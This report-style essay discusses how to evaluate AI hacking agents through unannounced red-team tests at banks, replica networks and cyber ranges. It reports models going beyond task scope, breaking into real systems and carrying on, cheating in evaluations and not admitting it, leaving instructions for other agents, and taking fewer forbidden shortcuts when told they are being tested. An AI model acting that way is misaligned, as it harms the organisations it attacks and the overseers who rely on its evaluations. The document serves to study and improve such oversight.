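An evaluator could avoid much of the danger by building a replica network and having real analysts monitor it without telling them it is a replica. Veldhuis, for example, might tell its security team that it has bought a small company and present the replica's alerts as that company's. If the agent crashed a server, no customers would be affected, and the evaluators could reset the network and try again.

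The replica would have to be convincing. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, which had no employees to imitate. Analysts would soon suspect a company where nobody forgot a password or called the helpdesk, so the evaluators would have to simulate this activity or hire people to do it. The deception would also be larger than in an ordinary test, because the analysts would spend weeks unknowingly protecting a replica. Veldhuis would need extra staff to keep its real systems equally well guarded.

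A replica can still be unsafe, because its alerts have to travel to the bank's real monitoring system and an agent might use that connection in the other direction. The bank could send copies of the alerts through equipment that physically allows data to flow only one way. The analysts would then need separate computers to investigate the replica. This might look odd, but Veldhuis could explain it as a precaution during the takeover.

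Alternatively, human testers could carry out an AI's plans on the live network. The model would receive the same output as the testers and propose the next command, and a tester would check each command before typing it. Stage-by-stage approval, scope limits and halts would then work much as they do now. If each of 5,000 commands took three minutes, the attack would take 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work for one person, which fits into a 12-week test.

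But the attack would be slower, and the testers might improve it without meaning to. An experienced tester would correct a mistyped address almost automatically, or hesitate over a command that seemed likely to set off an alarm. She should carry out clumsy but safe commands exactly as the model wrote them, and record every command she refuses or changes. The test would then give useful evidence about the model's planning, though not about how it would perform alone.

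AI developers could also test models on their own networks, against their own security teams. OpenAI is already working towards having its models continuously attack its research systems. A developer knows the model well, needs no outside provider, and has staff who work for the organisation that benefits from the evaluation. However, its network may hold the model and the records of the evaluation, which would give the agent unusual opportunities to interfere with both. The developer's defenders may also know far more about AI attackers than a bank's would.

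| Host | Danger to outsiders | Main loss of realism |
|---|---|---|
| Live bank, agent acts alone | Highest | Whatever the safety controls remove |
| Live bank, people carry out the AI's plans | Close to an ordinary test | Speed, and some of the model's mistakes |
| Replica with unaware analysts | Low if the isolation holds | Everyday activity and real consequences |
| Developer's own network | Depends on its connections to others | Unusual systems and expert defenders |

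An evaluator could first run the model against a replica of a bank, and then have people carry out its plans at a live one. If the model tried to leave the replica, the evaluator would learn this before any customer's money was at risk.

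## What an unannounced test could measure about an AI attacker

Suppose Veldhuis lets an AI agent attack its live network, and the agent captures one of the three flags before the defenders stop it. The bank learns a good deal about its weaknesses, but an evaluator learns much less about how dangerous the model is, because the same model might have captured all three flags at another bank, or none.

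### Five outcomes from two logs

The testers' log shows what the agent did and when, and the defenders' records show what they noticed and when. The ECB already asks the blue team to map its own actions onto the testers' timeline, so the reports of an ordinary TIBER-EU test contain most of what an evaluator would need to measure:

- **Flags reached:** how many of the agreed objectives the agent achieved
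- **Leg-ups needed:** how often the control team helped it, and at which stage
- **Time to first detection:** the time from the agent's first access until a defender treats its activity as a possible attack
- **Time to containment:** the time from that detection until the agent has no working access left
- **Share of steps detected:** the number of steps that defenders detected, divided by the number of scored steps

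The table matches the two logs for an invented attack. The agent starts at 09:00 on Monday with a laptop that the control team gave it as a leg-up.

| Step | Testers' log | Defenders' log |
|---|---|---|
| Copies passwords stored on the laptop | Monday 11:00 | Recorded, but no alert |
| Logs in to a file server | Tuesday 14:00 | Alert at 14:05, which an analyst closes as harmless |
| Copies the ten planted customer records | Wednesday 10:00 | Nothing |
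| Creates an administrator account | Wednesday 22:00 | Nothing |
| Logs in to the payments server | Thursday 01:00 | Alert at 01:10, analyst reports an intruder at 02:00, team cuts off access at 06:00 |

The agent reached one of three flags, with one leg-up. The defenders first detected it after 65 hours and took another 4 hours to contain it. They detected one step in five. If alerts the analyst dismissed also counted as detections, the first detection would have come after 29 hours, and the defenders would have detected two steps in five. Evaluators have to define detection before the test, or they could pick the definition that gives the result they want.

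They also have to define in advance what counts as a step. An agent might try 400 passwords in a minute, and counting each attempt as a step would give that minute more weight than the rest of the attack.

Containment is easy to misjudge from the defenders' log alone. Only the testers' log shows that the administrator account from Wednesday existed. If that account still worked at 07:00 on Thursday, the defenders hadn't contained the agent, even if they thought they had.

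The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Detection & Response Assessment Guide* (2024) includes a form for recording much of this. The form covers the date and time of each detection and containment, and whether the firm found the intrusion through its security work, through some other sign such as an overloaded computer, or because the testers told it. It also covers whether any detail of the test reached the monitoring team, in which case the detection times don't show how quickly a team with no warning detects an intrusion.

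Some attacks will end undetected. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that in July 2026 Anthropic told organisations its models had accidentally broken into their systems during evaluations, and that two of the organisations had not noticed. Leaving such cases out makes defenders look faster than they are. If one bank detects an agent after 10 days, another after 20 and a third not at all within 84 days, the two detection times average 15 days. The median for all three banks is 20 days, however long the third would have taken.

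Evaluators also need to check how the agent reached each flag, because an agent that finds a flag's contents in the control team's files hasn't shown that it can steal from a bank. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested for cheating sometimes tried to go outside a task's scope or break its rules, and that the models didn't reliably admit this when asked.

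### How little a few tests can show

The Bank of England's 2025 review covered 13 tests. Suppose one AI attacker had carried out all 13, against different firms, and had failed every time. If its true success rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of 13 failures is (1 − *p*)¹³. The highest success rate that still gives at least a 5% chance of this result is:

highest plausible success rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 21%

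A model that could rob one bank in five might therefore fail 13 times in a row. The next table gives the same limit for other numbers of tests, and how long those tests would take at a single bank that has a year-long test every three years.

| Tests, all failures | Highest plausible success rate | Time at one bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 year |
| 3 | 63% | 7 years |
| 13 | 21% | 37 years |
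| 59 | 5% | 175 years |

A success is more informative than a failure in one respect, because it proves that the model can carry out the attack. But one success in one test is still compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%.

Comparing two attackers takes more tests. Suppose defenders detect human testers in 80% of tests and an AI attacker in 50%. A standard formula gives the number of tests each attacker needs for an 80% chance of finding this difference, while keeping the risk of a false finding at 5%:

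tests per attacker = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 − 0.5)² ≈ 36

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false finding, and the 0.84 sets the chance of finding a real difference. Stricter versions of the formula give 39 to 45, so an evaluator would need roughly 40 tests per attacker, or 80 in all. CBEST would take about six years to run 80 tests at the pace of the 2025 review. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 70% versus 80%, would take nearly 300 tests per attacker.

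### Scoring many steps in each test

An evaluator can get more results from each test by scoring its individual steps. If 13 tests have 30 scored steps each, the evaluator has 390 results instead of 13.

But these results aren't independent. If Veldhuis has never connected its database servers to its monitoring system, the defenders will miss every step on those servers for the same reason. If an analyst catches the agent once, her colleagues will look harder for the next step. A step that gets the agent thrown out also prevents any later steps.

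Statisticians describe this with a correlation, *r*. It is 0 if the steps in a test are unrelated, and 1 if the defenders always catch all of them or none. With *m* steps in each test:

equivalent number of independent steps = all steps ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

| Correlation between steps | What 390 steps are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 390 independent steps |
| 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 40 |
| 1 | 13 |

At a correlation of 0.3, 13 tests per attacker, instead of 40, would be just enough to tell a 50% detection rate from an 80% one. Scoring twice as many steps in each test would raise the equivalent number only from 40 to 42, while running twice as many tests would double it. The real correlation is uncertain, but authorities could estimate it from the blue team reports of past tests.

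The saving has a drawback, because the share of steps detected does not measure whether defenders stopped the attack. They may catch only 20% of an agent's steps and still stop it, if they catch the right one, or they may catch 80% but only after the money has gone.

### Comparing an AI attacker with human testers

Differences between networks can hide differences between attackers. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had an AI model imitate five well-known hacking groups on two cyber ranges with AI defenders. All 10 attacks on a simulated company succeeded, while all 10 on a military network failed or stalled, whichever group the model imitated and whichever of two models defended the network. An evaluator who had tested one attacker on the company and another on the military network would have thought the first was far better.

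An evaluator can avoid this by sending both attackers against the same firm. Veldhuis might face human testers for six weeks and an AI agent for six weeks, with the same starting access, flags and rules for leg-ups. The evaluator would then compare the two results within each firm.

A bank helps to compare the two attackers only if their results there differ. A bank where both capture the payments flag, or both fail to, doesn't show which attacker is better. Suppose the results differ at five banks, and the AI does better at all five. Two equally good attackers would produce a result this one-sided, in either direction, about 6% of the time. With six banks, the figure falls to 3%. An evaluator therefore needs at least six banks where the results differ to meet the usual 5% standard, and probably many more banks in total.

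Human performance also varies. Lin and colleagues found that ten professionals who attacked the same university network scored from 25 to 111. An AI agent that beats one hired team may have beaten a weak one, so different firms should use different human teams.

### Why the second attack is not a surprise

A first attack on a firm changes how prepared its defenders are for a second. If they caught the first attacker, they may have reset passwords, repaired flaws and started checking alerts they used to ignore. If someone has told them about the test, they will also suspect that the next intruder is part of a test.

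Suppose defenders catch any attacker 50% of the time in a first attack and 80% of the time in a second. If the human testers always go first, defenders catch them 50% of the time and the AI 80% of the time, even though the two are equally stealthy. Choosing the order at random for each firm removes this bias on average, because defenders then catch each attacker 65% of the time.

Random order works less well if one attacker leaves the defenders more alert than the other. A noisy AI agent might put analysts on guard for a month, while quiet human testers might not. The safest comparison then uses only the first attack at each firm, which discards half the results. Waiting three years for a bank's next test would let the defenders relax, but by then the bank would have new staff, new systems and different flaws.

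It would be better to finish both attacks before revealing either. TIBER-EU already allows several scenarios in sequence, so the two attackers could share one 12-week test. Testers would have to remove the first attacker's tools and accounts before the second attack began. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that left public instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed.

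The defenders shouldn't know which attacker they are facing, or that one of them is an AI. Both attackers could use the same internet addresses and the same kinds of tools. The AI's speed may still reveal it, but slowing it to a human pace would remove one of the things the evaluator wants to measure. The people who match the logs afterwards have to judge whether a vague alert counts as a detection, so their copies shouldn't name the attacker either. The control team has to know which attacker is which to keep the test safe, so it should agree on fixed deadlines for leg-ups to avoid helping one attacker sooner than the other.

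### Models that recognise a test

An AI attacker might know it is being tested even when the defenders do not. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether records of AI conversations and tasks came from evaluations or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking. The newest model from each of the three American developers did better than its predecessors. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models have nearly caught up.

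The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether recognising a test changes what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they did otherwise. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety evaluations and in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its results substantially, with correct and wrong descriptions having opposite effects.

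Newer models may be more sensitive to signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a quick experiment and calls it very tentative. Adding one line that said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%. The share for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. But as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gives little idea of how those choices changed the model's behaviour.

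Most of this research concerns whether models behave well, not how well they can hack. A model that recognised a test at Veldhuis might hold back to appear less capable, or it might take more risks because it expected no real consequences.

A live bank has real employees and years of untidy files, so it should look less like a test than a cyber range does. The agent's instructions are harder to disguise, because they have to list the flags and the systems it must leave alone. This may matter less than it seems, since a criminal might also tell a model that the attack was an authorised test. But Hsu and Arnesen's findings suggest that the evaluator should be careful about mentioning the test's purpose, because an agent that knows the evaluator is measuring detection may be stealthier than one that is only trying to capture the flag.

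The opposite mistake is possible too. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) says that in the accidents Anthropic reported, the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise. IntelliNews describes one model that carried on after recognising that a system was real, and another that stopped once it concluded that its target was real. If an agent at Veldhuis stopped for that reason, the flags would record a failure even though the agent might have had the skill to succeed. The evaluator should check the log for the agent's reason, but it may not be there. AISI found that models often wrote nothing about why they took the actions it classed as cheating.

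### Other ways the result could mislead

The gateway and approvals that keep an agent safe also affect the measurements. They slow the attack, and traffic from one unusual machine could help analysts spot it. If the evaluator made the human testers use the same gateway and approvals, the comparison between the two attackers would be fairer, though the detection times might still be unrealistic.

Leg-ups raise the number of flags an agent reaches, so the evaluator should report each stage separately. Suppose an agent gets onto the payments network unaided in 3 of 13 tests. The control team helps it in the other 10, and it captures the flag in 9 of the 13. The headline success rate is 69%, but a rough estimate of its success without help is:

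3/13 × 9/13 ≈ 16%

Even a hint can make a large difference to what an agent finds. Lin and colleagues chose four flaws that people had found and their agent ARTEMIS had missed, then gave the agent hints of varying strength. With hints, it found each flaw at least once. They concluded that it had trouble noticing the flaws rather than exploiting them. A control team that says "look at the approval process" may therefore be spotting a flaw that the agent would not have noticed on its own.

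The model may also be out of date before anyone reads the result. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the hacking tasks the best models could reliably complete were doubling in length every 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At Veldhuis, about seven months pass between approval of the attack plan and the bank's summary. Even at the February rate, task length would roughly triple in that time. A success would still be a useful warning, because later models can probably do the same, but a failure would be little evidence of what later models can do.

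Outsiders would struggle to check any of this. Under the ECB's rules, the testers leave the bank's name out of their report and register every copy, and the bank keeps the report. The test manager may have to visit the bank to read it in full. This protects the bank but prevents other researchers from matching the logs again. A developer could pay for five tests and publicise only the one in which its model looked harmless. To prevent this, the evaluator could give the test manager a list of planned tests and measurements before the first attack, and an authority could publish anonymous totals for all the tests.

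### Questions for a cyber range

Ranges are much better for questions that need many repetitions. In one comparison of two ranges, AISI did 122 runs with seven models. The Decoder reports that a long run on an AISI range cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's models and $1.19 with a Chinese one. At $85 each, the 80 runs needed to tell a 50% rate from an 80% one would cost $6,800, plus the cost of building the range.

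| Question | Better setting |
|---|---|
| Which of two models is better at breaking in? | Range |
| Does a particular defence stop the model? | Range |
| Does the model act differently if it thinks it is in a test? | Range |
| Would it cause damage if nobody restrained it? | Range |
| Do busy analysts notice it among their usual alerts? | Live test |
| Do their managers believe them and act in time? | Live test |

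A cyber range lets the evaluator change one thing and keep the rest the same. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues could attack identical networks with and without defenders, which would not be possible at a bank. Ranges can also include people and some everyday activity. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes 134 attacks, about 30 for each type of defender. The researchers ran some attacks with simulated users and some without, and randomly removed machines from the network. The human operators were the best at avoiding false alerts.

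A live test could then check whether the range's results are realistic. Before the attack on Veldhuis, the evaluator would use those results to predict how long the defenders will take to notice the agent and which steps they will miss. If the evaluator predicts detection within 2 hours and the bank takes 65 hours, even this one test is good reason to doubt the range's detection times.
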